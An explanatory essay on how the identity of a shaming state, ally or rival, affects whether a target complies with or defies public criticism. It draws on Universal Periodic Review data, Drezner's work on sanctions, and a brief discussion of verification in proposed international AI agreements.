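# How the identity of the shaming state shapes compliance or defiance

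## What shaming between states is, and why the critic's identity might matter

In international relations, shaming is public criticism of a state for breaking a norm or a pledge, meant to lower that state's standing or change its conduct. Governments often shame one another, and states with very different relationships to the target can make much the same complaint. In 2010, France and other European governments condemned Iran after one of its courts sentenced a woman, Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, to death by stoning for adultery. Brazil, which was on friendly terms with Iran, condemned the sentence too. Rochelle Terman, a University of Chicago political scientist whose book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* appeared in 2023, said in an interview for the university's *Why shaming other countries often backfires* that pressure from Brazil "meant something very different from pressure from France".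 But Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had also offered Ashtiani asylum, so any difference may not have been due only to which state was speaking.

Throughout this subject, it is difficult to tell whether a government's response depends on who is criticizing it, because critics with different relationships to the government usually also say different things and have different things to offer it.

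Most of the research concerns human rights, where enforcement relies unusually heavily on public criticism. Terman told the University of Chicago that there are six core human rights treaties and that, on average, about 92 percent of states have ratified each. Governments still violate them every day. International courts and councils can issue rulings, but they depend on governments to carry them out. Short of war, states can only talk and use whatever leverage they have to back it up.

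### What counts as shaming

The critic is the state that voices the criticism, and the target is the state that receives it. Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, counts press releases, official statements, speeches and reports as government shaming, whether a government issues them alone or through a forum such as the UN General Assembly. Private criticism between ambassadors does not count, because nobody else hears it. Much of the purpose of shaming is to be heard by the target's citizens, the critic's own voters, and third-party audiences, meaning other governments and publics that watch the exchange.

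Some scholars define shaming much more narrowly. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, reserves the term for emotionally charged criticism that denounces or humiliates, and that attacks who the violator is as well as what the violator did. He places it at the harsh end of a scale. Factual reports, constructive recommendations and numerical rankings are at the mild end. Pointed criticism of a policy, the naming of a legal violation, and calls to punish a specific act fall in the middle.

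Snyder took the ten most recent reports on Human Rights Watch's list in March 2019 and judged that six to eight of them criticized a government in a way that amounted to shaming. He found that three, and possibly two more, attacked something central to a group's identity. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether shaming works simply because one uses a broader definition and counts twice as many cases. The broad definition is more useful for studying relations between governments, whose criticism of each other is often a dry sentence in a UN meeting, but it covers everything from a polite recommendation to open abuse.

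Private organisations such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch also shame governments, and much of the older research pools them with foreign governments, UN bodies and the press. Pooled this way, the data are no use for studying the critic's identity. Terman and Voeten (2017) point out in *The relational politics of shame* that even studies comparing kinds of critic mostly treat "foreign governments" as a single category, which groups a target's closest ally with its worst enemy.

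Criticism is also hard to separate from material pressure. Terman recounts in an essay for Public Seminar how Western governments condemned a Ugandan bill against homosexuality, which in some versions carried the death penalty. Donor countries suspended aid at the same time, so whatever Uganda did next was a response to both. Who speaks for a state can be unclear as well. In 2014 the American senator Ted Cruz introduced a resolution to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo, and some people in China proposed a "Snowden Street" for the American embassy in Beijing. A senator does not speak for the American government, but a foreign public may not make that distinction.

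The definition includes two possible aims, affecting the target's standing or its conduct, because a critic may care about only one of them. In a second interview with the University of Chicago, Terman lists three reasons why states shame: to enforce a norm they want kept, to win approval from an audience, and to stigmatise the target. A government that wants to stigmatise the target loses nothing if the target carries on as before, and may even prefer that.

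### Who counts as an ally, and who as a rival

Most of this research uses "ally" loosely, to mean a state with close strategic ties to the target. A formal ally has a defence treaty with the target. Terman and Voeten borrow the idea that strategic ties consist of regular exchanges of things both states value, and that both would be worse off if the exchange ended. The states may exchange weapons, money, votes or a promise of protection, and each of these has its own measure.

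| Tie | How Terman and Voeten measure it | Does it run in one direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-policy agreement | Distance between two states' positions, estimated from UN General Assembly votes | No |
| Military alliance | Whether a formal alliance exists, yes or no | No |
| Arms supply | Whether one state supplies weapons to the other, yes or no | Yes |
| Aid | Share of a donor's aid that goes to the recipient, or of the recipient's aid that comes from the donor | Yes |

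The voting measure, geopolitical affinity, needs a little explanation. A statistical model reads each government's record of UN votes and assigns it a position *x* on a line, so that governments which vote alike end up near each other. The affinity of states *i* and *j* is then

affinity = −|x_i − x_j|

Because of the minus sign, a higher score means the two governments are closer. Two governments at the same point score zero, the highest possible value, and two at 1.5 and −0.5 score −2.

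These measures often give different results. In September 2015 a US State Department official, asked about Saudi Arabia's nomination to chair a UN human rights panel, welcomed it, saying "We're close allies". The United States sold Saudi Arabia many weapons, but the two countries had no mutual defence treaty and often voted on opposite sides in the General Assembly. A researcher would classify them as friends based on arms sales, but as something closer to strangers based on UN votes. Brazil and Iran also had no defence treaty in 2010.

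The measures also capture different reasons for listening to a critic. A target may give way to a treaty partner because a public quarrel would make others doubt that the two would defend each other. A critic that votes the same way as the target is hard to dismiss as hostile. An arms supplier or aid donor can cut off its support, so the relationship is at least as much a matter of power as of friendship. Terman and Voeten therefore expect arms and aid to give influence only to the state that provides them, but treat votes and alliances as binding both sides equally. If targets give way to their arms suppliers, that is weak evidence that friendship persuades, because a supplier with no friendly feeling could get the same result.

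A rival is a state that the target expects to be in conflict with over security, power or status. None of the four measures identifies rivals. Two governments on different continents can vote against each other at the UN for decades without expecting conflict, and their affinity score will be much like that of real enemies. Even if states listen less to those they disagree with at the UN, it takes a further argument to show that they become more defiant when rivals criticize them.

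### Four ways a target can answer

A government complies with criticism when it changes its conduct in the direction the critic asked for, whatever its motive. In her review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Aloisi (2024) reports Terman's suggestion that Saudi Arabia released some political dissidents in reaction to American criticism over the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The releases would be a step toward compliance even if the Saudi government had made them for some domestic reason. It is much harder to show that the criticism caused them.

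A government can also accept the criticism in words only. The clearest example comes from the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), the UN process in which states examine each other's human rights records and each state under review must declare publicly which recommendations it supports. Terman and Voeten think this acceptance has some weight, because an accepted recommendation comes up again at the next review and gives activists a promise to quote. Sceptics say such promises are only for show, and each view could be right about different governments.

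The target state can ignore the criticism. Complete silence is fairly rare, and officials more often say something that commits them to nothing. Terman's scheme, as Aloisi describes it, has a middle category called deflection, in which the target plays down the violation or tries to justify it. If we consider only the state's conduct, deflecting criticism is the same as ignoring it.

Finally, the shamed state can defy the critic by refusing openly, often to win approval at home. In 2015 the European Union decided to label goods from the occupied Palestinian territories. Israel's ambassador in Washington, Ron Dermer, then announced that all of the embassy's holiday presents that year would come from the occupied West Bank and Golan Heights, and he explained why in a letter to the recipients.

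Backlash is a different thing again: opinion or conduct moves away from what the critic asked for. Terman (2016), in *Backlash*, her doctoral dissertation, folds this into defiance, which she defines as an increase in the offending behaviour, or in commitment to it, out of "a proud, shameless reaction against the shaming agent". It is worth keeping the two apart. A government can refuse at the top of its voice and go on exactly as before, which is defiance without backlash. Opinion can also harden while ministers stay quiet. Terman cites an observer of the Caribbean who thought that support for the death penalty had grown among officials and the public during years of foreign pressure to restrict it. (The observation leaves open whether the pressure was the cause.)

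The distinctions matter because different research methods measure different outcomes. Survey experiments capture changes in opinion, UPR records show whether states accept recommendations, and only close case studies provide much evidence about conduct. Terman complained in 2016 that most studies of human rights shaming allowed for only two outcomes, improvement or no change, which left no category for targets that got worse.

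### Agreements without penalties

Shaming between states matters to more than specialists because many treaties lack enforcement, some by design. Under pledge-and-review, states set their own commitments, and other states hold them to those commitments through scrutiny rather than penalties. The standard example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Each party writes its own target, reports on its progress, has the report examined by experts and other parties, and every five years files a new target that should go further than the last. The agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

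The Paris Agreement's predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, set binding emissions targets that the participants negotiated collectively. According to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, that strictness probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States, while letting states choose their own targets helped Paris reach more than 190 parties. States join easily because joining binds them to little. If a state then sets a weak target or misses a good one, the agreement lets the others do little more than criticize it publicly.

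If governments respond to criticism from friends but dismiss it from rivals, review will work well among allies and badly between hostile blocs. An agreement whose most important members are rivals will then be weakest where it is most needed. If compliance instead depends mainly on the accuracy of the criticism or on bargaining power, the remedy is better evidence or more to bargain with, and the choice of critic matters little.

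Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has raised the question again. The *Harvard International Review* piece and Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* both use the Paris climate agreement as the model for an AI agreement. Other proposals are far stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of AI training runs and halting dangerous research. Under either design, these two rivals would have to monitor each other, and they already criticise each other's AI practices in public.

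Much of the technical work on AI agreements is about how states would monitor each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that verification is needed because no state will hold back its own AI development if it cannot trust the others to do the same, since holding back alone could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Verification can show that a state has broken the rules, but it does not determine how other states respond, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expressly leaves enforcement out of its scope. Where an agreement has no penalties, the response is mostly public criticism.

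The human rights research may not carry over fully to this setting, because Terman limited her dissertation to norms with fairly low material stakes, such as women's rights, and set aside those that affect national security or trade. Giving way on a stoning sentence does not make a government weaker than its neighbour, but slowing its AI development might, or the government might believe so. It could refuse for that reason alone, whichever state was asking.

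### Four explanations

Scholars divide roughly into four camps over how much the critic's identity matters, and why. The first, led by Terman and Voeten, holds that friendship makes criticism persuasive, because the target has a relationship to lose and because friends seldom criticise unless they mean it. The second argues that giving in to a rival looks weak, so leaders refuse for fear of appearing to be "kowtowing to the enemy" (Conley Tyler 2026, *The shamer's dilemma*). The third, represented by Snyder, holds that people resist any outsider, friendly or not, who seems to look down on their group. The fourth argues that friendship matters less than what the critic asks for, whether the charge is true, whether the target accepts the norm, and what the critic can give or withhold.

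These views can all be partly true, and in easy cases they agree. All of them predict that a bitter enemy's insult about a cherished custom will fail. They disagree in mixed cases. If an old friend lectures a country about its religious law, the friendship view predicts some change and Snyder's view predicts anger. If a rival makes an accurate charge and controls something the target badly needs, the leverage view predicts a concession, but the fear of looking weak makes one less likely, especially when the demand is public.

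## The view that allies' criticism persuades and rivals' criticism provokes

Terman argues that a government has a reason to keep quiet about how another state treats its citizens if it needs that state's weapons, votes or trade, and a reason to speak up if it wants that state weakened. The target knows this, so it can infer much about a critic's motives from who the critic is. Terman calls her theory relational because she expects the tie between two states to shape both whether one criticises the other and how the other responds.

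### What it costs to criticise

Criticising a friendly state puts the relationship at risk. In UChicago News' *When does shaming work*, Terman notes, for example, that the United States was reluctant to shame Saudi Arabia over the 2018 killing of Jamal Khashoggi. The Saudi government resented the criticism it did get and threatened to retaliate economically. Terman similarly argues that many Muslim governments have stayed silent about China's treatment of the Uyghurs because they fear undermining a profitable partnership.

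Both weaker and stronger partners hold back from criticising each other. Terman and Voeten quote an African diplomat who said he would "think twice" before criticising Western donors. When the Obama administration approved $1.3 billion in military aid to Egypt after President Sisi's crackdown on dissenters, Secretary of State John Kerry raised human rights only in oblique platitudes at a press conference beside his Egyptian counterpart. The United States was by far the stronger party, but it valued the partnership too much to say more.

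A rival risks little by criticising. It has no partnership to lose and it gains when the target's standing suffers, so it has reason to criticise whether or not it cares about the norm, and to be as inflammatory as it can. Terman thinks that friends criticise only when they care strongly about the norm, and that even then they soften what they say.

Terman and Voeten argue that governments criticise friends because some officials believe in the norm and because an outraged public sometimes demands it. They leave the question of when these motives outweigh the reasons to stay silent to later research. This gap matters because how much a target can learn from an ally's criticism depends on why the ally spoke.

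### What the target learns from who is speaking

An example with invented numbers illustrates the credibility argument. Suppose the target initially thinks a critic is equally likely to care or not care about the norm. A rival criticises with probability 0.9 if it cares and 0.8 if it doesn't, since it has other reasons to attack. An ally criticises with probability 0.3 if it cares and only 0.03 if it doesn't.

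After the rival criticises, the target should believe that it cares with probability

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

and after the ally criticises, with probability

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.91

The rival's criticism moved the target only from 50 percent to 53 percent, while the ally's moved it to 91 percent.

What does the work here is the ratio between the two probabilities, and not how rarely the ally speaks. An ally that criticised 3 percent of the time whether it cared or not would be rare and completely uninformative. The ratio also shrinks if the ally has other reasons to criticise. If an ally that doesn't care would still speak up with probability 0.15, say to placate angry voters before an election, the target's belief rises only to 67 percent. (Voters' anger might itself be a reason for the target to worry, if it could end the partnership.)

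Believing that a critic is sincere is not yet a reason to do what it asks. The target must also have something to lose by disappointing it. Put crudely, the target gives way when

p × L > C

where *p* is its belief that the critic really cares, *L* is what it would lose if a critic that cares were disappointed, and *C* is the cost of changing its conduct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that changing costs 5, that the ally's goodwill is worth 10 and the rival's is worth 1. For the ally, 0.91 × 10 is 9.1, and the target gives way. For the rival, 0.53 × 1 is about 0.5, and it doesn't. It would not give way even if it were certain that the rival was sincere, because 1 is still less than 5. So what sinks the rival's criticism, in this version, is the lack of a valued tie. Doubts about the rival's motives merely make it easier to say no. And the rival faces a further handicap that the inequality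 leaves out, which is that giving in to it can look like "kowtowing".

Both parts matter for the ally. If the target thought criticizing was as easy for the ally as for a rival, the left side would be 0.53 × 10, or 5.3, which is barely enough.

An ally's criticism can work without any threat. Terman and Voeten assume that governments anticipate how a partner might react and consider this when making decisions, as people do with friends. The target also does not need to agree that it did something wrong. In *Response to David Keen's Review of The Geopolitics of Pressure* (2025), Terman compares a state under criticism to a person who moves to another culture, is shamed under norms entirely foreign to them, and changes their behaviour to fit in.

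The same reply addresses the common advice that critics should appeal to values they share with the target. Terman suggests that this helps because it shows the target that the critic wants to cooperate and isn't merely hostile, rather than for the more obvious reason that it reaches the target's conscience. She treats hypocrisy as the reverse case. When a hypocrite criticises, the target becomes defensive because it can plausibly assume that the critic is using the norm as a weapon. This account is neat, but it makes the theory harder to test. If rhetoric can signal friendliness, a rival that chose its words well could presumably earn some of a friend's credibility, and the critic's identity would matter somewhat less than the theory first implies.

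### Why shaming is commonest where it works least

An ally's criticism carries weight because the target wants to keep the relationship, but the ally wants to keep it too, so it is reluctant to criticise. A rival has no such relationship, so it criticises freely and the target ignores it. Most shaming therefore happens where it is least likely to help. In her Public Seminar essay, Terman calls this the "politicization paradox", in which practices meant to punish violations can encourage them.

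In the invented example above, with even odds of caring, the rival criticises on 85 percent of the occasions when it could, and the ally on about 17 percent. Suppose the target then concedes to 40 percent of the ally's criticisms and 5 percent of the rival's. A researcher who pooled all the criticisms would find that shaming worked about 11 percent of the time, because most of them came from the rival, and might well conclude that it hardly works at all. This is one reason to distrust older studies that recorded only whether a state had been shamed.

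In Terman's theory, the imbalance does not correct itself, because a rival that wants to stigmatise the target has no reason to stop when the target resists. Her advice is therefore addressed to the target's allies. Terman told UChicago News that leaders who want to protect human rights must be willing to risk security or economic benefits by criticising their partners.

But if allies followed this advice by criticising as readily as rivals do, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, their criticism would be no more informative than a rival's. The target would still have a relationship to protect, but it would learn little about which complaints the ally would risk that relationship over. The advice therefore makes most sense for governments that criticise selectively.

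### How the Universal Periodic Review works

Testing these claims requires many cases in which different states criticise the same target about similar issues and the target must answer each of them. The Universal Periodic Review comes close to meeting these conditions.

The UN set up the Universal Periodic Review in 2006 along with the Human Rights Council, which replaced the discredited Human Rights Commission. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, had complained that states sought seats on the Commission "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticize others". The review was meant to reduce this by covering every member state. Participation is voluntary, but all members take part, and each is reviewed about every four and a half years. The first cycle began in 2008 and the fourth in November 2022.

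A review goes roughly like this:

1. The state under review submits a report on its own human rights record. Private organisations may send in information, but they do not present it to the working group.
2. The state presents its report at a session in Geneva that typically lasts three and a half hours. It has 70 minutes to speak and the other governments have 140 minutes between them.
3. Any UN member may make recommendations, as may the Holy See and Palestine, which are observers. Each speaker gets about three minutes.
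4. The state under review must declare publicly which recommendations it supports and which it doesn't.
5. Three states chosen by lot compile a report of the proceedings, and the state under review has until its next turn to act on what it accepted.

Speaking time is limited, so the state under review has an incentive to recruit friendly states to fill it. Terman and Voeten describe Tunisia's 2008 review, where 64 states spoke and more than 50 used their time to congratulate it. Japan, a donor, called Tunisia a model of democracy. France, also a donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and free expression.

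Critics of the process think such politics corrupts it. Terman and Voeten think the process is inherently political. They quote Sergio Vieira de Mello, the UN human rights chief, who told government delegates in 2003 that for some of them to call others political was "a bit like fish criticizing one another for being wet".

Terman and Voeten disagree with other scholars about how such a review could affect governments. Constructivists, who think that states care about belonging and esteem, expect governments to learn the norms of the international community from it. Liberal institutionalists expect it to spread information that affects a state's reputation and helps activists at home. On both accounts, the effect depends on how far the target has strayed from a common standard. Terman and Voeten expect a target to learn something narrower, namely which conduct is putting which of its relationships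 at risk. If they are right, a state should respond differently to the same recommendation depending on which government makes it.

### Who criticises whom

Terman and Voeten used records of the first 20 sessions, which UPR Info, a private organisation in Geneva, had collected and labelled by hand. The records contain 41,066 recommendations from reviews of 192 countries in the first cycle and 112 in the second. Terman and Voeten sorted the recommendations into three levels of severity. The lowest level consists of praise and requests for minimal change, such as sharing best practices. Recommendations at the middle level ask for something general, often with a verb such as "encourage". Those at the top level ask the state to change its behaviour.

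They first looked at the critics, taking all 58,224 pairings of a state under review with a government that could have spoken. The government made a recommendation in about a quarter of them. Because the governments that choose to speak are not a random sample, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which estimates which governments speak and then how severe they are, correcting for that selection. The method requires a variable that affects whether a government speaks but not how harshly. They used membership of the Human Rights Council, whose members usually have staff in Geneva who are expected to attend.

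The results mostly fit the theory. Criticism was on average 0.13 points milder on the three-point severity scale when the critic was one standard deviation closer to the target in geopolitical affinity (about one point on the affinity scale). Formal allies were 0.04 points milder, or 0.06 when affinity was left out. States were 0.08 or 0.09 points milder towards their arms suppliers, and donors were 0.06 to 0.08 points milder for each additional tenth of their aid budget that went to the target. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, arms suppliers were not reliably milder towards their customers.

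These differences are modest on a scale from 1 to 3. The results also complicate the idea that allies keep silent, because formal allies and states that vote alike were more likely to speak at each other's reviews. Their recommendations tended to be mild, but formal allies still made 1,454 at the top level of severity, and states that export arms to the target made 339. These severe recommendations make it possible to study what happens when friends criticise.

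The best evidence on rivals comes from *Who gets picked on and why* (Jang and Woo 2025), a study of the recommendations North Korea has made as a reviewer of other states. In 2021 North Korea's delegation told Australia to "end deep-rooted racism, racial discrimination, and xenophobia". It has advised China to continue protecting its citizens' economic, social and cultural rights.

Jang and Woo examined 537 reviews between 2008 and January 2021, and North Korea made recommendations in 111 of them. They counted a recommendation as shaming if it asked the target to change something or consider changing it, and as "back-patting" if it praised or encouraged the target. An average country had a 5 percent chance of receiving at least one shaming recommendation if it had not imposed its own sanctions on North Korea, and a 33 percent chance if it had. UN sanctions did not count, since every member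 is party to them. No country that had imposed its own sanctions received a back-patting recommendation.

North Korea was also more likely to shame countries that voted differently from it in the UN. As a country's voting distance from North Korea rose from 0 to 3, its chance of being shamed rose from 4 to 17 percent, and at the far end of the scale it was around 40 percent. This result held up less well than the one on sanctions once Jang and Woo accounted for a 2014 UN inquiry into North Korea's own abuses, after which North Korea became a much more active reviewer.

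The study is a useful supplement because sanctions are a better sign of hostility than UN votes. Its most telling result is that the target's actual human rights record made no significant difference to whether North Korea shamed it. The credibility argument applies most clearly here, because a government that criticises its enemies regardless of how they behave gives no information about their behaviour. Still, North Korea is an extreme case, and not all its targets are enemies. Cuba and Vietnam, both friends, are among the ten countries it has shamed most, perhaps because the definition of shaming is broad enough to include fairly gentle requests.

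### Whose recommendations governments accept

The target's response is the more important half of the theory. The review records only whether the target accepts a recommendation, and acceptance may not lead to changed conduct. Targets accepted 96 percent of the least severe recommendations, 84 percent of those in the middle and 56 percent of the most severe. Because friends make less severe recommendations, any comparison between friends and rivals has to account for severity. Otherwise friends would seem more persuasive only because they ask for less.

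The researchers controlled for the severity of each recommendation and for which of eight groups of human rights issues it concerned. They also included fixed effects for the critic, the target and the year. The critic effects account for lasting differences between critics such as Norway and Cuba, so the results depend on how each critic fares with closer and more distant targets, compared with how other critics fare with the same targets. The target effects account for the tendency of some governments to accept nearly every recommendation. The researchers also controlled for the difference between the two states' human rights records and for whether they were in the same region.

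The table gives the change in the chance of acceptance, in percentage points. The "together" columns come from a calculation that included all four ties, and the "alone" columns come from calculations that each included only one tie. "Not reliable" means the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Tie | All recommendations, together | All recommendations, alone | Most demanding, together | Most demanding, alone |
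|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity one standard deviation higher | +6 | +6 | +8 | +8 |
| Critic supplies the target with arms | +5 | +6 | +6 | +7 |
| Formal alliance | +1 (not reliable) | +3 | +2 (not reliable) | +4 |
| Critic provides all of the target's aid, not none | +9 | +4 (not reliable) | +5 (not reliable) | 0 (not reliable) |

The affinity result is the strongest. It holds in every version of the analysis and is larger among the most demanding recommendations, which are harder for the target to accept. If a recommendation had the average 56 percent chance of acceptance, a critic one standard deviation closer to the target would raise that to roughly 64 percent. The arms result also holds throughout, but a supplier can get its way without any friendship. The aid result appears or disappears depending on which other factors are included. Its nine-point effect is also for a donor that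 goes from providing none of a country's aid to providing all of it, which no real donor does. For a donor that provided a fifth, the effect would be about two points.

The results for formal alliances are disappointing for the theory. A defence treaty is about as valuable a tie as a state can have, so if governments concede to protect valuable ties, allies should have an obvious advantage. They have an advantage only when the analysis leaves out affinity. Terman and Voeten suggest that states with similar interests tend to form alliances, so the two measures overlap and the alliance effect gets lost. That may be right, but it also means that most of the evidence for the theory comes from UN voting, which measures how much states agree with one another at least as well as it measures how much they need one another.

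Allies' recommendations may also be accepted more often because states that vote alike want similar things, and so recommend what the target was already inclined to do. State fixed effects do not rule this out, since agreement depends on the pair. The controls for content help, but they are coarse, and Terman and Voeten overstate the similarity of the recommendations they compare by calling them substantively identical. According to the verb lists in Jang and Woo, UPR Info's coders place "establish" and "abolish" in the same top category. An ally's request to establish an inspectorate against torture and a rival's request to abolish the death penalty would probably be coded as equally severe demands on the same broad issue, although most governments would find the first much easier to accept.

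The ideal test would follow the same two states as their relationship warmed or cooled, to check whether the target's answers changed. Terman and Voeten could not do this because each pair appears only once or twice in their data. They reran the analysis with a different method, using the share of each critic's recommendations that the target accepted, and the findings on both affinity and arms supply held up.

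In Terman and Voeten's estimates, the critic's identity has a clear and consistent effect on whether governments accept a recommendation, but in most ordinary cases what the critic asks for has a larger one. This is at odds with their conclusion that "the critic matters just as much as the criticism". Moving from the mildest to the most demanding kind of recommendation lowers the chance of acceptance by 28 percentage points. Offsetting that would take an increase in affinity of between four and five standard deviations, which for North Korea is about the distance between its closest and its most distant counterpart in the world. Among the most demanding recommendations, governments were 16 points more likely to accept those about women, children and trafficking than those in the comparison group, and 12 to 14 points less likely to accept those about migration.

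The UPR data are fairly good evidence that criticism from friendly states is more persuasive, but they are no evidence that criticism from rivals makes things worse. They record whether a government supports a recommendation, not whether it then does more of what was criticised, so a refusal to a rival looks the same whether the target was indifferent or enraged. Affinity is also not a measure of rivalry.

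### Evidence that rivals provoke

For evidence, Terman relies on survey experiments and on the cases in her 2023 book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. Her most detailed case is Iran's stoning sentence against Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani. Aloisi reports that Iran accused Western states of spreading misinformation about its laws and pointed out that the United States executes people too. One would expect that response from any government. Terman's stronger claim, which David Keen of the London School of Economics quotes in his review of the book, is that Iran's officials came to defend stoning as a matter of religious identity and independence because so much of the world was shaming them for it. If so, criticism from abroad increased their commitment to the practice, which would be backlash as well as defiance.

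Another of her examples of a rival is China, which answered American accusations about Xinjiang by attacking the United States over its treatment of minorities and its conduct abroad. This response was defiant, but it doesn't show that American criticism led China to treat the Uyghurs worse. Russia's law against homosexuality, which attracted Western criticism before the 2014 Winter Olympics, better supports the view that a leader can benefit from a rival's disapproval. Aloisi reports Terman's argument that the law strengthened Vladimir Putin's hold on power and won him support from people and some governments abroad who saw Western pressure as cultural imperialism. It is hard to say how much of that support came from the criticism and how much from the law itself.

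The main example of successful criticism by an ally is again Saudi Arabia, which released some political dissidents after American criticism over Khashoggi. According to Aloisi, Terman argues that more reforms would have followed if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure and not recognised the crown prince's immunity. That may be true, but it can't be tested, and one set of prisoner releases is little evidence for it.

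One of Keen's own cases supports the theory more than he claims. During Sudan's famine in the late 1980s, reluctance to shame its government, then a tentative Western ally, did serious damage. Public exposure eventually helped to end the famine and later improved aid workers' access to the south of the country. Sudan also moved away from the West and towards the Middle East, and Western governments lost influence that, in Keen's view, they have never recovered. Publicity therefore worked on an ally but damaged the alliance, a risk that might make a government hesitate to use it. Keen himself warns that engagement with an abusive government can easily turn into complicity if it goes on too long.

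Terman's most vivid example of backlash is harder for her theory to explain. When Western governments condemned Uganda's bill against homosexuality and suspended aid, Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of their independence. According to her Public Seminar essay, it was the first bill to pass unanimously since the end of military rule in 1999. President Yoweri Museveni, who by all accounts wanted something more moderate, had little room to refuse. He signed it in 2014, and it was later annulled on a technicality. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda thought Museveni signed precisely because President Obama had threatened him in public.

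But the United States and the other Western donors were paying for part of Uganda's budget, which hardly made them rivals, and under the theory a country should listen to its donors. The theory could still hold if donors stop looking like friends when they criticize together and back the criticism with a threat, or if Ugandans never thought of them as friends. Either might be true, but then the aid, which an outside researcher would have counted as a close strategic tie, was a poor guide to how Ugandans would react to the criticism.

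## The view that giving in to a rival looks weak

A government that gives in to a rival will probably face that rival again, and it will be in a worse position if the rival has learned that pressure works or has gained something it can use next time. A government expects fewer disputes with an ally, so it has less to fear from conceding to one. On this view, allies get their way largely because giving in to them is safe, whatever the target government feels about the friendship.

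The fullest version of the argument concerns economic sanctions. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) studied cases in which one state threatens to disrupt trade, aid or finance unless a target state meets a stated political demand. He argues that a target holds out against a rival because what it concedes may strengthen the rival in later disputes, and because conceding makes the rival look like a tough negotiator and the target like a soft one.

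The expectation of conflict also makes a sender readier to threaten sanctions against a rival, because it will put up with a costly stalemate. It threatens an ally only when sanctions would hurt the ally a lot and itself very little. Drezner therefore expects sanctions between rivals to be common but achieve little, and sanctions between allies to be rare but achieve much. Even when sanctions would hurt a rival far more than the sender, he predicts only moderate concessions.

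Terman describes much the same pattern for shaming but attributes it to the lack of a relationship to protect. In Drezner's account, the target may refuse a rival even when it has a great deal to lose. The two accounts also differ on strangers, meaning states that are neither useful to the target nor likely to quarrel with it. If targets comply because of friendship, a stranger should do about as badly as a rival. But a stranger with something to withhold should do about as well as an ally if targets resist because they fear later demands.

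### The choice as a rule

The target concedes if

E > C + F

where *E* is the expected loss from ignoring the critic (the *p* × *L* of the earlier example), *C* is the cost of making the change, and *F* is the expected cost of the later demands that conceding would bring on.

One way to work out *F* is to suppose that, each time the target concedes, there is a probability *r* that the critic comes back with another demand of the same size, and that the target concedes again. Refusing ends the matter. The total cost of conceding is then

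C + rC + r²C + … = C / (1 − r)

and *F* is whatever this adds to the original *C*. The table applies the rule to an ally and a rival that ask for the same change and can do the same damage if the target ignores them. All the numbers are invented.

| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from ignoring the critic (*E*) | 9 | 9 |
| Cost of the change (*C*) | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that conceding brings another demand (*r*) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
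| Expected cost of later demands (*F*) | 0.6 | 5 |
| Total cost of conceding (*C* + *F*) | 5.6 | 10 |
| What the target does | Concedes | Refuses |

The target would refuse any critic for which *r* was above about 0.44. The rival could still succeed by raising the pressure until *E* was more than 10, or by asking for less. If the demand cost 4, the total cost would be 8 and the target would comply. This fits Drezner's prediction that rivals get small concessions rather than none.

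*F* includes only the later demands that conceding *causes*. If the rival had a 50 percent chance of making more demands whatever the target did, those demands would be no reason to refuse this one. The target would compare 9 with 5 and concede. So the argument depends on whether giving in makes further demands more likely, or at least on whether leaders think it does.

### What happened when states threatened sanctions

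Drezner opens with two cases from the early 1990s. In the first, UN sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but it still refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory. In the second, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and then lost the June 1992 election. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to freeze the building of new settlements and got the guarantees.

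The contrast is less clear than it looks. Iraq had to give up a country it had just conquered, which is a much larger demand than a halt to building. Israel's leader also refused. Israel conceded only after voters had replaced him, although both American and Israeli officials thought the pressure had contributed to his defeat.

Iraq's later experience does illustrate the fear of further demands. After the war, the Security Council made lifting the sanctions conditional on Iraq disclosing its weapons programmes, recognising the border and paying reparations. Removing Saddam Hussein was a further, unstated aim. A ruler who believes sanctions will continue until he is gone has little reason to make the smaller concessions.

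Drezner also used a larger sample of 116 sanctions episodes compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Over 35 percent count as successes by the strictest definition, and under 30 percent as complete failures. Drezner thinks sanctions have a worse reputation than these results justify because the famous cases are mostly between rivals. His statistical tests supported both parts of his argument, that senders threaten rivals more readily and that allies concede more. In *Global Economic Sanctions*, a review of the field, Drezner (2024) also concludes that economic coercion works more often than scholars used to believe.

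Drezner quotes the database's compilers, who admitted that they had overlooked sanctions which major powers imposed "in comparative secrecy to achieve relatively modest goals". He says that allies typically use quiet pressure on each other, so the database has the least evidence where his theory most needs it. Most of its cases also date from the Cold War, when the division into two blocs may have affected who gave way to whom.

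Russia's treatment of the other former Soviet republics is a better test, because one powerful state made similar demands of many weaker ones. Drezner counted 39 Russian attempts to coerce the 14 republics during their first five years of independence. Russia wanted them to join its treaties, give it military bases, old Soviet assets and stakes in strategic industries, and treat ethnic Russians better. Governments often shame each other over issues like the last of these. Russia pressured its adversaries more often, and at greater cost to itself, but its allies conceded far more.

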